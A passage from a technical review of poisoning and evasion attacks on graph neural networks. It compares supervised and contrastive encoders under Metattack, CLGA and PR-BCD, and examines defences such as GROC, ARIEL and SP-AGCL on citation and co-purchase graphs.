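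This advantage of labels has limits. Cora's standard split labels only 140 of the 2,708 papers, and no choice of weights lets a GCN ignore one particular edge. An attacker can also concentrate on the few labelled nodes, because a supervised loss has terms only for those nodes, whereas a contrastive loss has a term for every node.

### How Metattack uses labels

Metattack repeats two steps. It trains a surrogate GCN on the labelled nodes of the current graph, then estimates how flipping each pair of nodes would affect the surrogate's errors and flips the most damaging pair. Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, write the problem as

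$$\min_{\hat A}\;\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat A,X),\hat Y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathcal L_{\text{sur}}\big(f_\theta(\hat A,X),Y_L\big).$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{sur}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the known labels $Y_L$, and $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is a negative cross-entropy, so the attacker minimises it by making the surrogate's predictions worse. The attacker also wants errors on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their classes, so for these nodes $\hat Y$ contains pseudo-labels predicted by a GCN trained beforehand.

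The weights $\theta^*$ depend on the graph, so the gradient has to account for training. If the surrogate trains for $T$ steps with learning rate $\alpha$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{A}\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}=\nabla_f\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\cdot\Big(\nabla_{A}f_{\theta_T}-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_T}f_{\theta_T}\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{A}\nabla_{\theta_t}\mathcal L_{\text{sur}}\Big).$$

The term $\nabla_A f_{\theta_T}$ measures how an edge changes the outputs of the trained network, as in an evasion attack. The sum measures how the edge would have changed each step of training. Researchers call the whole expression a meta-gradient. CLGA retrains its encoder after every flip, but Zhang and colleagues define its gradient with the weights held fixed, so that gradient has no counterpart to the sum.

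#### The bias towards labelled nodes

Yoon and colleagues ran Metattack on the largest connected part of CiteSeer, with 10% of the nodes labelled and a budget of 5%, and counted which pairs it flipped. The table also includes an attack by projected gradient descent (PGD), which doesn't differentiate through training. The last row shows the values calculated for random choice. The numbers are averages, so they are not whole.

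| Flipped pairs on CiteSeer | Both nodes labelled | One node labelled | Neither node labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |
| Random choice of 182.5 pairs | 1.8 | 32.9 | 147.8 |

Metattack rarely changes pairs of unlabelled nodes, although they make up 81% of all pairs. It makes about 0.9 changes per labelled node and 0.09 per unlabelled node, in a graph where the average node has 3.5 neighbours.

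The surrogate's training loss sums over only the labelled nodes, so an edge affects training only if it changes the output of at least one of them. An edge attached to a labelled node changes that node's output directly. An edge between two unlabelled nodes can affect training only through a nearby labelled node, and the second layer dilutes the change before it reaches that node's output.

Several tests by Yoon and colleagues support this explanation. When they measured the two parts of the gradient separately, the direct effect on the outputs was about the same for all three kinds of pair, while the effect on training was much larger for pairs with a labelled node. When they gave the surrogate more labelled nodes, the attack flipped more pairs of unlabelled nodes. They also fixed the surrogate's weights in advance, which removes the sum. The flips then spread more widely, but the attack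 did much less damage.

That last result shows that the bias is partly a side effect of an effective strategy, which is to disrupt a supervised network's training through its labelled nodes. PGD, which spreads its changes much more evenly, reduced a GCN's accuracy on CiteSeer only from 73.9% to 73.3%, while Metattack reduced it to 65.9%.

Yoon and colleagues tried to keep the benefit and reduce the bias. Their attack, Metacon, adds a contrastive loss on the unlabelled nodes to the surrogate's training loss, so that edges between unlabelled nodes also affect the training. One version uses a loss much like that of GRACE, and the other uses a loss that needs less computation and compares the columns of the output instead of pairs of nodes. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN with 5% of the edges changed.

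| Dataset | No attack | Metattack | Metacon, GRACE-like loss | Metacon, cheaper loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.6% | 76.9% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| CiteSeer | 73.9% | 65.9% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| PolBlogs | 95.0% | 76.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Cora-ML | 85.3% | 76.4% | 76.0% | 75.7% |

The gains are consistent but no larger than two points, and on Cora and Cora-ML they are within about one or two standard deviations. Yoon and colleagues also tuned their own attack but ran the others with published settings. The bias therefore seems to weaken Metattack only slightly. Involving the unlabelled nodes is also not enough by itself to strengthen the attack. When the added loss rewarded the surrogate for reconstructing edges, the attack on CiteSeer became weaker, with GCN accuracy at 70.2%.

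#### Why Metattack also harms contrastive encoders

An attack that concentrates on labelled nodes still works against a contrastive encoder, even though the encoder has no labelled nodes during training. With 10% of Cora's edges changed by Metattack, Zhang and colleagues measured 63.3% accuracy for a GCN and 61.7% for GCA.

One reason is that both models average over neighbours, and Metattack inserts edges between papers on different topics. Another may be the test itself, because the logistic regression that tests the embeddings trains on the labelled nodes, whose surroundings Metattack has damaged most. If the attack and the classifier use the same labelled nodes, the classifier learns from the worst embeddings in the graph.

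The evasion results of In and colleagues suggest that this second effect is small, because GRACE lost almost as much accuracy when the graph was changed only after training as it did under poisoning. If the classifier was also trained on clean embeddings, as the word "evasion" implies, damaged training data cannot explain much of the loss. Drawing a new set of labelled nodes after the attack would settle the question.

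Disrupted training matters more for supervised networks than for contrastive ones. Fixing the surrogate's weights weakened Metattack considerably. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, a single change with Nettack caused an average of 27.8% of targets to be misclassified under evasion and 32.5% under poisoning. Contrastive training could still be easy to disrupt, since the poisoned graphs in the GRACE experiment came from Metattack, which optimises against the training of a supervised surrogate. An attack that differentiated through contrastive training would be a fairer test, but CLGA does not do this.

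### Label-free attacks on supervised networks

An attacker with no labels can still run CLGA and publish the poisoned graph, hoping to harm whoever trains on it. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on a two-layer GCN, training logistic regression on its embeddings as they did for GCA.

| Attack on Cora | GCN, 1% budget | GCN, 10% budget | GCA, 1% budget | GCA, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
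| Metattack | 78.3% | 63.3% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Random-walk attack | 82.4% | 79.5% | 74.9% | 76.7% |
| CLGA | 78.6% | 76.9% | 73.2% | 68.1% |

These results do not include clean accuracies, so the total losses are unknown, but the accuracies at the two budgets can be compared. When CLGA's budget rises from 1% to 10%, GCA loses another 5.0 points and the GCN only 1.7. With the same increase in Metattack's budget, the losses are almost equal, at 14.2 points for GCA and 15.0 for the GCN.

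Yoon and colleagues repeated the test with a budget of 5% and reported accuracy on the clean graphs. On Cora, CLGA lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 81.2%, while random changes lowered it to 82.7%. On CiteSeer, the GCN's accuracy was 72.4% after CLGA and 73.3% after random changes. On Cora-ML, random changes did slightly more damage, leaving accuracy at 84.0%, compared with 84.8% for CLGA. CLGA had a larger effect on PolBlogs, where it lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 88.2%, but Metattack lowered it to 76.6%.

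Results were similar for two other supervised networks on Cora. GraphSAGE, which processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours, fell from 81.6% to 80.7% under CLGA. The graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, fell from 83.8% to 81.3%.

Raising the contrastive loss is a poor way to raise classification errors in a network that learns from labels. A theorem by Yoon and colleagues helps explain why. Under simplifying assumptions, such as balanced classes and a GCN without nonlinear steps, the contrastive loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy. Lowering the contrastive loss in training therefore limits how high the cross-entropy can be, but an attacker may raise the contrastive loss without raising the cross-entropy.

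Labels help an attacker more against a supervised model than against a contrastive one. On Cora at 10%, an attacker with labels lowers the accuracy of a GCN by 13.6 points more than an attacker without them, and that of GCA by 6.4 points more. The gray-box assumption that the attacker has these labels is less plausible for a payment network than for a citation network, because only the bank knows which accounts it has found to be fraudulent.

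### One encoder, several tasks

A supervised classifier is normally used for the task it was trained on, so its owner can notice an attack by monitoring accuracy on that task. The provider of a contrastive encoder may not know how the embeddings will be used. One poisoned graph can affect topic classification, link prediction and clustering at once, and the damage may differ greatly between them, as the fall in GCA's clustering score under CLGA showed.

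In the transfer experiments, link prediction on Cora with a GCN's embeddings had an AUC of 0.815 under CLGA and 0.818 under Metattack, both at a 10% budget. In topic classification with the same GCN, Metattack had done 13.6 points more damage than CLGA. The GCN's protection from CLGA was specific to the task it had trained for, so a supervised encoder loses much of its advantage when people reuse it for other tasks.

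Harm to several tasks also depends on what the provider distributes. If users download finished embeddings, they receive all the damage and cannot remove it by cleaning the graph. If they download the encoder's weights and run the encoder on their own clean graph, they avoid the corrupted averages and are left only with whatever harm the training did. In and colleagues tested the opposite combination, an encoder trained on a clean graph and run on an attacked one, so their results do not show how well a poisoned encoder works on clean data.

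### Defences that need labels

Many defences for supervised networks use labels to learn which edges are reliable. For example, a network can learn edge weights together with its classifier, reducing the influence of edges that cause it to misclassify labelled nodes. In and colleagues divide the field into methods that adjust the messages between nodes and methods that clean the graph, and note that most methods of each kind depend on labels.

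Yoon and colleagues tested three supervised defences on Cora after Metattack changed 5% of the edges. ProGNN, which learns a cleaned graph together with the classifier, fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%. RGCN, which reduces the influence of uncertain neighbours, fell from 81.6% to 75.6%. GCN-Jaccard, which deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features and then trains an ordinary GCN, fell from 79.1% to 77.4%.

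GCN-Jaccard is the only one of the three with a cleaning step that works without labels, so that step could be placed unchanged in front of a contrastive encoder. The other two would need a new training objective. The best result in this test came from a method that uses labels.

Relying on labels becomes a weakness when the labels are wrong. In and colleagues gave part of CiteSeer's training nodes false labels and compared supervised defences with contrastive ones. The contrastive defences did better when 40% or 50% of the labels were false. This is unsurprising at that level of error, since supervised methods use the false labels both to classify and to clean the graph, while a contrastive method uses them only in its final classifier.

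### Below the feature-only baseline

Like a supervised GCN, a contrastive model can perform worse than a baseline that uses only node features. On graphs poisoned with Metattack before training, In and colleagues compared GRACE with a version that replaces the GCN with a network that doesn't use edges.

| Dataset | GRACE without edges | GRACE, no attack | GRACE, 5% budget | GRACE, 25% budget | Lowest tested budget at which edges hurt |
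|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 63.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 51.3% | 20% |
| CiteSeer | 68.0% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 61.2% | 20% |
| PubMed | 82.4% | 85.9% | 81.3% | 71.3% | 5% |
| Amazon-Photo | 87.2% | 92.0% | 89.5% | 87.1% | 25% |
| Coauthor-CS | 92.1% | 92.3% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 5% |

A graph's edges are often less worth defending than those of Cora, the usual example. Cora's edges add 19 points to the accuracy of GRACE, so an attacker needs a large budget to cancel the benefit. On PubMed, the edges add 3.5 points, and an attack on 5% of them is enough to cancel that. On Coauthor-CS, they add only 0.2 points, so someone who expects an attack on such a network has little reason to use the edges for this task.

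Damage on this scale requires well-chosen edges. A separate experiment by In and colleagues doubled the number of edges in Cora by inserting random ones. GRACE still reached 65.1%, slightly above the version without edges. Metattack pushed it lower with a fifth as many changes.

### Adaptive attacks on contrastive models

In the experiments so far, the poisoned graphs were mostly made by attacking one model and then given to another. An adaptive attack is optimised against the model being tested. Guerranti and colleagues applied adaptive attacks to contrastive models in the evasion setting. They kept the trained encoder and linear classifier fixed and, knowing all the weights of both, searched for edges that would mislead the two together. They attacked the supervised networks in the same way after ordinary training.

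Their strongest attack was usually PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent). It treats the entries of the adjacency matrix as numbers between 0 and 1 and updates a random block of them using the gradient. It keeps the useful entries, replaces the others with newly drawn ones, and then converts the result back into edges. Because it never handles the whole matrix at once, it avoids the memory problem of CLGA. It has been run on graphs with up to 100 million nodes.

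Guerranti and colleagues report the loss relative to clean accuracy,

$$R=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{attacked accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}},$$

and use the worst result of all the attacks they tried. The attacker could change 5% of the edges. GraphCL, one of the contrastive methods in the table, makes its views by dropping nodes, changing edges, masking features or taking parts of the graph.

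| Model | Trained with labels | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Yes | 23.5% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| GCA | No | 22.1% | 27.5% | 27.8% |
| GraphCL | No | 24.0% | 21.9% | 27.3% |
| DGI | No | 9.1% | 7.5% | 5.2% |

In the paper's discussion, the contrastive models are described as generally the worst or second worst on these datasets, but the figures are less clear. On Cora and CiteSeer, the GCN's loss is between those of GCA and GraphCL. GCA and GraphCL both lose more than the GCN only on PubMed, by about three points. DGI loses far less than any other model on all three datasets.

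The discussion also states that contrastive models were more robust than the GCN on OGB-arXiv, a network of 169,343 papers. The summary of results gives losses of 82.7% for the GCN and 72.7% for GraphCL, but the detailed results in the appendix give 27.3% and 41.8%, which reverses the order. DGI's loss is 11.5% in both places, so the claim holds for DGI but is doubtful for GraphCL.

#### Classifying whole graphs

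Guerranti and colleagues also tested models that classify entire graphs, such as proteins and other molecules, and found larger differences there. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) is a supervised network that adds up the features of neighbours instead of averaging them. InfoGraph extends DGI to collections of graphs. AD-GCL learns which edges to delete to make the altered graph as different as possible from the original, and trains the encoder to represent the two similarly.

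| Model | Trained with labels | PROTEINS | NCI1 | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Yes | 8.0% | 54.6% | 87.6% |
| GIN | Yes | 30.2% | 49.2% | 74.5% |
| GraphCL | No | 38.9% | 55.9% | 75.3% |
| InfoGraph | No | 50.8% | 78.1% | 68.9% |
| AD-GCL | No | 64.3% | 80.0% | 61.7% |

On PROTEINS, the GCN fell from 74.0% to 68.0%, while AD-GCL fell from 73.7% to 26.3%. The median graph in this dataset has 26 nodes and 49 edges, so a 5% budget allows only about two changes. AD-GCL's adversarial training only deletes edges, so the encoder is never trained on graphs with added ones.

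The gap between 8.0% and 64.3% exaggerates the effect of the training signal. The supervised GIN loses 30.2% on the same dataset, so much of the gap must come from the type of network. GraphCL is the best match for GIN because Guerranti and colleagues gave both the same number of layers, width, learning rate and number of training passes. GraphCL loses 8.7 points more than GIN on PROTEINS, 6.8 more on NCI1 and 0.8 more on DD. Accuracies under attack vary by up to ten points between runs, so these differences are only weak evidence that contrastive training is at a disadvantage. AD-GCL and InfoGraph lose less than both supervised networks on DD.

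#### The result for DGI

DGI's small losses are the most surprising result in the study. Guerranti and colleagues suggest that its training may explain them, since DGI learns to tell a real graph from a corrupted one instead of making two altered copies agree, but they leave the question open. Depth alone does not explain the small losses. A changed edge reaches fewer nodes in their one-layer DGI than in the two-layer GCN, but GraphCL also has one layer and loses 24.0% on Cora.

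The poisoning results of In and colleagues are much less favourable. They tested DGI-ADV, which alternates DGI's training with adversarial training to make it more robust. When Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges, DGI-ADV's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 48.1%. This was the lowest accuracy of all the methods they compared, three percentage points below undefended GRACE.

These findings need not conflict. At the 5% budget that Guerranti and colleagues used, DGI-ADV lost only 5.1% of its clean accuracy. It collapsed at budgets they didn't test. The adversarial training may also have removed whatever protected the original DGI. When Zhu, Ai and colleagues poisoned graphs by changing 20% of the edges, plain DGI did better than GRACE under Metattack but slightly worse under CLGA.

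A low loss can also mean that the attack failed. Gradient-based attacks such as PR-BCD work poorly when a model's gradients are misleading, even if harmful edges exist. A simple check is to give the model poisoned graphs made for other models. If these do more damage than the adaptive attack, the adaptive attack has missed harmful edges. At 5% on Cora, the transferred Metattack graph did less damage to DGI-ADV than the adaptive attack did to DGI. This shows no sign of such a failure so far, although the variants and data splits differ.

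### How far the tests can be trusted

Every attack gives only an upper bound on a model's worst-case performance, because a better attack might exist. Adaptive attacks usually give tighter bounds than transferred attacks or random changes. In the tests by Guerranti and colleagues on Cora, random changes alone would have made both the GCN and GCA look robust. Randomly changing 5% of the edges lowered the GCN's accuracy by 1.3% and GCA's by 1.0%, whereas PR-BCD lowered them by 23.5% and 22.1%.

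The choice of attack can also change the ranking. Under PR-BCD, the GCN and GraphCL were nearly equal. Under a greedy variant of PR-BCD, performance on Cora fell by 9.3% for the GCN and 16.4% for GraphCL, which by itself would suggest that contrastive training is harmful.

In 2022, Felix Mujkanovic and colleagues argued for adaptive tests of supervised defences. Yoon and colleagues cite the group's finding that attackers with full knowledge can severely degrade supposedly robust models. Ngo and colleagues recount that the group had warned that graph researchers had not learned the "bitter lesson" of computer vision, where defences had looked strong mainly because nobody had designed attacks against them.

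Metattack's surrogate is a GCN, so it is close to an adaptive attack on the GCN but a transferred attack on GCA. Their accuracies under Metattack, 63.3% for the GCN and 61.7% for GCA, therefore do not show that the two are equally vulnerable. An attack that used labels and was designed against GCA would probably lower its accuracy further.

#### The same attack with different results

The experimental set-up can affect results far more than whether training is supervised or contrastive. Each pair of measurements in the table uses the same method, dataset, attack (Metattack) and budget.

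| Method and dataset | Budget | In and colleagues | Other measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCA on Cora | 10% | 75.8% | 61.7%, Zhang and colleagues |
| GCA on CiteSeer | 10% | 73.0% | 29.5%, Zhang and colleagues |
| GRACE on Amazon-Photo | 20% | 87.5% | 32.5%, Zhu, Ai and colleagues |

The gap is 14 points in the first row and more than 40 in the others, partly because the experiments were set up differently. In and colleagues attacked Amazon-Photo by repeatedly sampling 3,000 nodes and running Metattack on the sample, which presumably weakens the attack. For the citation networks, they used attacked graphs that other researchers had published, while Zhang and colleagues ran the attack themselves and used the public split, which has far fewer labelled nodes. With gaps this large, a difference of a few points between a supervised model in one paper and a contrastive model in another is meaningless.

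#### Small graphs, large budgets and unequal tuning

Most of the evidence comes from graphs with a few thousand nodes. On Cora's largest connected part, which has 2,485 papers, a 25% budget allows 1,267 changes, so each paper has about one changed edge on average. Few attackers could make so many changes without anyone noticing. Large budgets show where a method breaks down, but methods may rank differently at 1% than at 25%.

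The models in a comparison also tend to differ in more than their training. Guerranti and colleagues did no tuning and used the settings from each method's original publication. On Cora, the GCN therefore had 16 hidden units, GCA had 256, and DGI and GraphCL had 512. On the clean graph, the GCN reached 77.6% and DGI reached 83.2%. Some of the difference in robustness may come from width or from how well each model performs on the clean graph.

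Ngo and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for supervised networks by comparing fixed settings with settings chosen on validation data. For one combination of attack and network, the misclassification rate under poisoning changed by 15 percentage points on average. The tuned networks were generally more vulnerable on Cora and CiteSeer, but sometimes less vulnerable on PubMed. The direction of tuning's effect is therefore unpredictable, so nobody can correct the results of untuned networks afterwards.

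### Where supervised networks stand in 2026

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues is the most thorough of these studies, with more than 453,000 experiments. It covers networks trained with labels, so it offers only an indirect comparison with contrastive models.

A defence can work very well against attackers who do not know about it. GNNGuard, which removes or weakens edges between dissimilar nodes, cut the misclassification rate on Cora from 33% to 7.5% when Nettack poisoned the graph with one change per target. The most successful of the seven attacks against GNNGuard reached 10.3%. Nettack's advantage also mostly disappeared, since the crude rule that picks edges by degree and features reached 6.9%. Across all defended poisoning tests on homophilous graphs, that rule was the best attack in 18 of 45 cases.

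These results are a reason to test defences with adaptive attacks. Attacks optimised against an undefended surrogate are apparently so specific to it that a defence can make them no more effective than a simple heuristic. Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence, arguing that a real attacker would not know which defence is in use. They did run adaptive and fixed-surrogate versions of PR-BCD and found only marginal differences. But using a defended model's gradients is a weaker test than designing an attack around how the defence works.

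A perfect score on the benchmark can be misleading. No attack on GNNGuard succeeded on Chameleon, a heterophilous graph of Wikipedia articles, because GNNGuard had removed every edge. The model then used only node features, so no edge could affect it.

Other findings apply to both kinds of training. Without any defence, high-degree nodes were misclassified only 5% to 28% of the time, much less often than low-degree nodes, which agrees with In and colleagues' analysis of GRACE. Scale is also a problem for both. On OGB-arXiv, Ngo and colleagues could complete only three of the seven attacks, on two networks, within their limit of 120 hours per run. One of these attacks still made a GCN misclassify 37% of the targets with a single change per target.

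Better features have helped supervised networks too. Ma and colleagues replaced the usual word counts with features from language models and tested 24 combinations of features and networks under poisoning. The new features gave higher accuracy and smaller relative losses than a baseline with simple word features, especially at high attack budgets. The advantage also appeared on a citation network published after many of these language models, so it did not depend on the dataset possibly having been in their training data.

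This fits the comparison with the feature-only baseline. The better a paper's own features predict its topic, the less a classifier depends on the neighbours that an attacker can change. A contrastive encoder can take the same features as input, so in principle the improvement does not require labels. But the networks in this study learned from labels, and contrastive training might use the features differently.

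### What a fair comparison would involve

A fair test would change only the training signal. The supervised and contrastive models would have the same encoder type, depth and width, the same features, and the same labelled nodes for the classifier. Both would be tuned equally on clean validation data. As controls, an untrained encoder would show how much damage comes from averaging alone, and a feature-only model would show when the edges stop being useful.

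Each model would then face an adaptive attack designed for it and the poisoned graphs made for the other models, and its score would be its lowest accuracy under any of them. For poisoning, the attack on the contrastive model should differentiate through contrastive training, as Metattack does through supervised training. This takes a lot of memory. Yoon and colleagues needed 22.4 GB on Cora when they added a GRACE-like loss to Metattack's surrogate, four times as much as without it. Their less memory-intensive loss needed 6.3 GB, which suggests such attacks are feasible at least on small graphs.

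An evaluation should include attacks with and without access to labels, because contrastive and supervised models respond so differently to CLGA. Budgets should start at one or two changes per node, with a limit for each node, and the evaluation should report results separately for low-degree and high-degree nodes. It should also test the same poisoned embeddings on link prediction, clustering, and a classifier with newly drawn labelled nodes, to measure harm beyond one task. At least one graph should be as large as OGB-arXiv, on which PR-BCD can run but the original CLGA cannot.

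## Training with additional views

Someone training a contrastive encoder on a possibly poisoned graph can keep every edge and change the views whose embeddings the encoder learns to match. GRACE randomly deletes edges to make its views but never adds any. Some defences deliberately add links between unrelated papers to a view, while others add a view that ignores the edges.

### Inserting edges during training

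*Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Jovanović, Faber and colleagues, 2021) introduced GROC, which both inserts and deletes edges in the views. In each training step, GROC picks ten nodes, called anchors, and masks features at random in both views. It then computes the anchors' contrastive loss and the gradient of that loss with respect to each nearby edge. Like CLGA, it uses these gradients to choose deletions and insertions that should raise the loss, but it then trains the encoder to lower the loss on the altered views.

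Computing gradients for every absent edge would take too much computing power, so GROC limits the candidates to edges that would connect an anchor to a node that is near another anchor but more than two steps from the first. Cora has at most 27,080 such candidates, out of 3.66 million absent edges. GROC gives all the candidates a tiny weight while it computes the gradients, then keeps the top 0.4%, or at most about 108 edges.

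Jovanović and colleagues tested GROC with Nettack, which changed up to five edges or features per target after training. The first results column shows accuracy on Cora's ordinary test nodes, and the others are for 40 targets.

| Method on Cora | No attack | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 81.6% | 63.0% | 40.0% | 23.5% |
| GRACE with chosen deletions | 82.4% | 65.5% | 41.0% | 27.5% |
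| GROC | 77.0% | 69.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% |

Choosing the deletions by gradient helps only a little. Most of the improvement comes with GROC, which also inserts edges, and Nettack's changes are mostly insertions. But GROC also compares each anchor with far fewer negatives than GRACE does, so the insertions may not explain all of the improvement.

The gain of 14 points at five changes amounts to five or six of the 40 targets. Accuracy on the clean graph falls by 4.6 points, and training takes about ten times as long. On CiteSeer, GROC was six points better than GRACE at one change and half a point worse at five. Jovanović and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and they did not test poisoning.

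### ARIEL step by step

ARIEL adds a third, adversarial view to GRACE's two random views. Feng, Jing and colleagues describe it in *ARIEL* (2023), an extended version of their 2022 conference paper. Each training step has five parts.

ARIEL samples a subgraph by drawing 500 nodes at random on most datasets and keeping only the edges between them. This avoids computing gradients for every pair of nodes in the graph. On Coauthor-Physics, a network of 34,493 physicists, an ARIEL step takes 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.88 for GRACE.

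The sampling also removes most of the edges. On Cora, a sampled paper keeps an average of 0.7 of its 3.9 neighbours, and about half the sampled papers have none left. The encoder therefore trains largely on the papers' own words, even before the random views delete more edges.

**Making the random views.** ARIEL deletes edges and masks features in the subgraph as GRACE does, which gives the views $G_1$ and $G_2$.

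**Building the adversarial view.** ARIEL looks for an altered graph that agrees as little as possible with the first view:

$$G_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{G'}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(G_1, G').$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss. ARIEL may change as many edges as 10% of the existing ones (about 18 in a typical subgraph of Cora) and shift each feature by up to 0.5.

The search uses projected gradient descent. ARIEL gives each pair of nodes a probability of being flipped and raises the probabilities whose gradients are positive. If the probabilities add up to more than the budget, it subtracts the same amount from all of them, then sets any below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. For example, with a budget of 1.2, the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. After five rounds, ARIEL flips each pair with its final probability.

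**Computing the loss.** The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(G_1,G_2) + \epsilon_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(G_1,G_{\text{adv}}) + \epsilon_2\,\mathcal{L}_I .$$

The second term makes the embeddings agree with those from the adversarial view. The third, called information regularisation, stabilises the training. Let $h_i$ be node $i$'s embedding from the unaltered subgraph, $u_i$ and $v_i$ its embeddings from the random views, and $s$ their similarity. Then

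$$\mathcal{L}_I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big\{2s(u_i,v_i) - s(u_i,h_i) - s(v_i,h_i),\; 0\big\},$$

where $N$ is now the number of nodes in the subgraph. The penalty applies when two altered copies resemble each other more than they resemble the original. If $s(u_i,v_i)$ is 0.9 and the other two similarities are 0.7, node $i$ contributes 0.4.

Feng and colleagues derive this condition from the data processing inequality, a theorem that further processing cannot add information. But the theorem limits information only on average, which doesn't imply a limit for each node. Their proof gets a per-node limit by replacing an average over all possible originals with a single term, so the penalty is better understood as a heuristic. It does work in practice, and on Amazon-Photo, where training sometimes collapsed without learning anything, the penalty prevented this.

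Every 20 steps, ARIEL multiplies $\epsilon_1$, the weight of the adversarial view, by 1.1, so the weight more than doubles over 200 steps. This lets the encoder learn from easier comparisons first.

#### Results on poisoned graphs

Feng and colleagues poisoned graphs by changing 20% of the edges with Metattack and masking 20% of the features at random.

| Dataset | GRACE, clean | ARIEL, clean | GRACE, poisoned | ARIEL, poisoned |
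|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.4% | 84.3% | 78.6% | 80.3% |
| CiteSeer | 69.5% | 72.7% | 63.2% | 69.1% |

ARIEL's lead on the clean graphs is about half its lead on the poisoned ones. The adversarial view improves the embeddings in general and adds a further one to three points under attack. On poisoned Cora, DGI, which has no adversarial view, scored 80.8%, slightly better than ARIEL.

The attack in this experiment was unusually weak. In and colleagues used the same budget on Cora and measured 55.2% for GRACE and 57.7% for ARIEL, both more than 20 points lower. Still, ARIEL's lead over GRACE was similar, at 1.8 points in this experiment and 2.5 in theirs.

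### Starting from a poisoned graph

The main objection to ARIEL as a defence against poisoning is that it builds its adversarial view from a graph that already contains the attacker's edges. Like CLGA, ARIEL searches for changes that raise the contrastive loss, so it tends to add more damage of the same kind. Training then makes the embeddings of the poisoned graph agree with those of a more heavily poisoned one.

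In the earlier example of simple averaging, a node with one genuine neighbour received a false one with orthogonal features, and its similarity to its clean average fell to 0.894. If the adversarial view adds a second false neighbour, with features orthogonal to all the others, the similarity between the poisoned average and the doubly poisoned one is 0.913. The loss rewards raising the similarity between these two poisoned averages, but not the similarity to the clean average.

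ARIEL does hardly any better when it trains on a clean graph and is attacked afterwards (evasion) than when it trains on a poisoned graph. In and colleagues tested both cases on Cora. At a budget of 25%, ARIEL reached 52.8% under poisoning and 53.2% under evasion, while GRACE, which has no defence, reached 51.3% and 51.5%. ARIEL's weakness must therefore come mostly from something other than the poisoned training graph, most likely the final pass, in which the frozen encoder averages over every inserted edge.

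### The loss of feature similarity

In and colleagues raise another objection, which also applies to clean graphs. The adversarial view connects nodes with dissimilar features. An encoder trained to give a node the same embedding with and without these neighbours learns to depend less on the features that distinguish the node from them. As a result, nodes with similar features may end up with less similar embeddings.

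They measure this with an overlap score. For each node, they find the $k$ nodes with the most similar features and the $k$ nodes with the most similar embeddings. If $A^{k\text{NN}(X)}$ and $A^{k\text{NN}(Z)}$ are the graphs that link each node to these nearest neighbours, the score is

$$OL = \frac{\left|A^{k\text{NN}(Z)} \cap A^{k\text{NN}(X)}\right|}{\left|A^{k\text{NN}(X)}\right|}.$$

The score is the number of links that the two graphs share divided by the number in the feature graph. With $k = 10$, as in the experiment, a score of 0.4 means on average four of the ten papers closest to a given paper by vocabulary are also among the ten closest by embedding.

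On CiteSeer and Coauthor-CS, adversarial training lowered the score at every attack budget. In and colleagues measured this on GRACE-AT, their own adversarially trained version of GRACE, not on ARIEL.

A low score is not necessarily bad. GRACE-AT scored lower than GRACE but classified nodes more accurately. Raw features have a perfect score of 1, yet on clean Cora they classify papers far worse than GRACE's embeddings do, because averaging over citations is meant to move a paper away from its own vocabulary. Losing similarity probably matters more in link prediction, where linked nodes tend to have similar features. On Coauthor-CS and Coauthor-Physics, ARIEL predicted links worse than every other method compared.

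In and colleagues also cite results on heterophilous graphs, where they expect feature information to be especially useful. They describe ARIEL as worse than GRACE on these graphs, but in their results it does worse on only four of the six. On two of those four, Texas and Cornell, the gap is about three points, which is smaller than the variation between runs.

### A view built from features

SP-AGCL, proposed by In and colleagues, adds a view that no inserted edge can affect. This view omits the original edges and links each node to the five or ten nodes with the most similar features. For a paper in Cora, the neighbours in this view are the papers with the closest vocabulary, whether or not a citation connects them.

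SP-AGCL also has two random views and an adversarial one. If $Z^1$ and $Z^2$ are the embeddings from the random views, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(Z^1,Z^2) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}(Z^1,Z^{\text{adv}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}(Z^1,Z^{k\text{NN}(X)}).$$

The last term trains the encoder to give each node similar embeddings in the citation graph and the feature graph. This encourages the encoder to give more weight to words that a paper shares with similar papers. If a false citation makes the two embeddings differ, the loss rises even when both random views contain that citation, whereas GRACE has no independent graph to compare against.

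To build its adversarial view, SP-AGCL computes CLGA's gradients once and flips all the chosen edges together, which takes about a quarter of the time of ARIEL's repeated search. It also removes words from papers but never adds any. According to In and colleagues, adding words produces combinations that don't occur in real papers and makes the adversarial view too different from the original.

In and colleagues tested the parts separately on graphs poisoned with Metattack. The first and last rows of the table come from their main experiment.

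| What GRACE trains with | Cora, 15% | Cora, 25% | CiteSeer, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random views only | 66.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| Adversarial edges | 64.8% | 50.6% | 55.3% |
| Adversarial edges and word removal | 68.8% | 52.0% | 64.1% |
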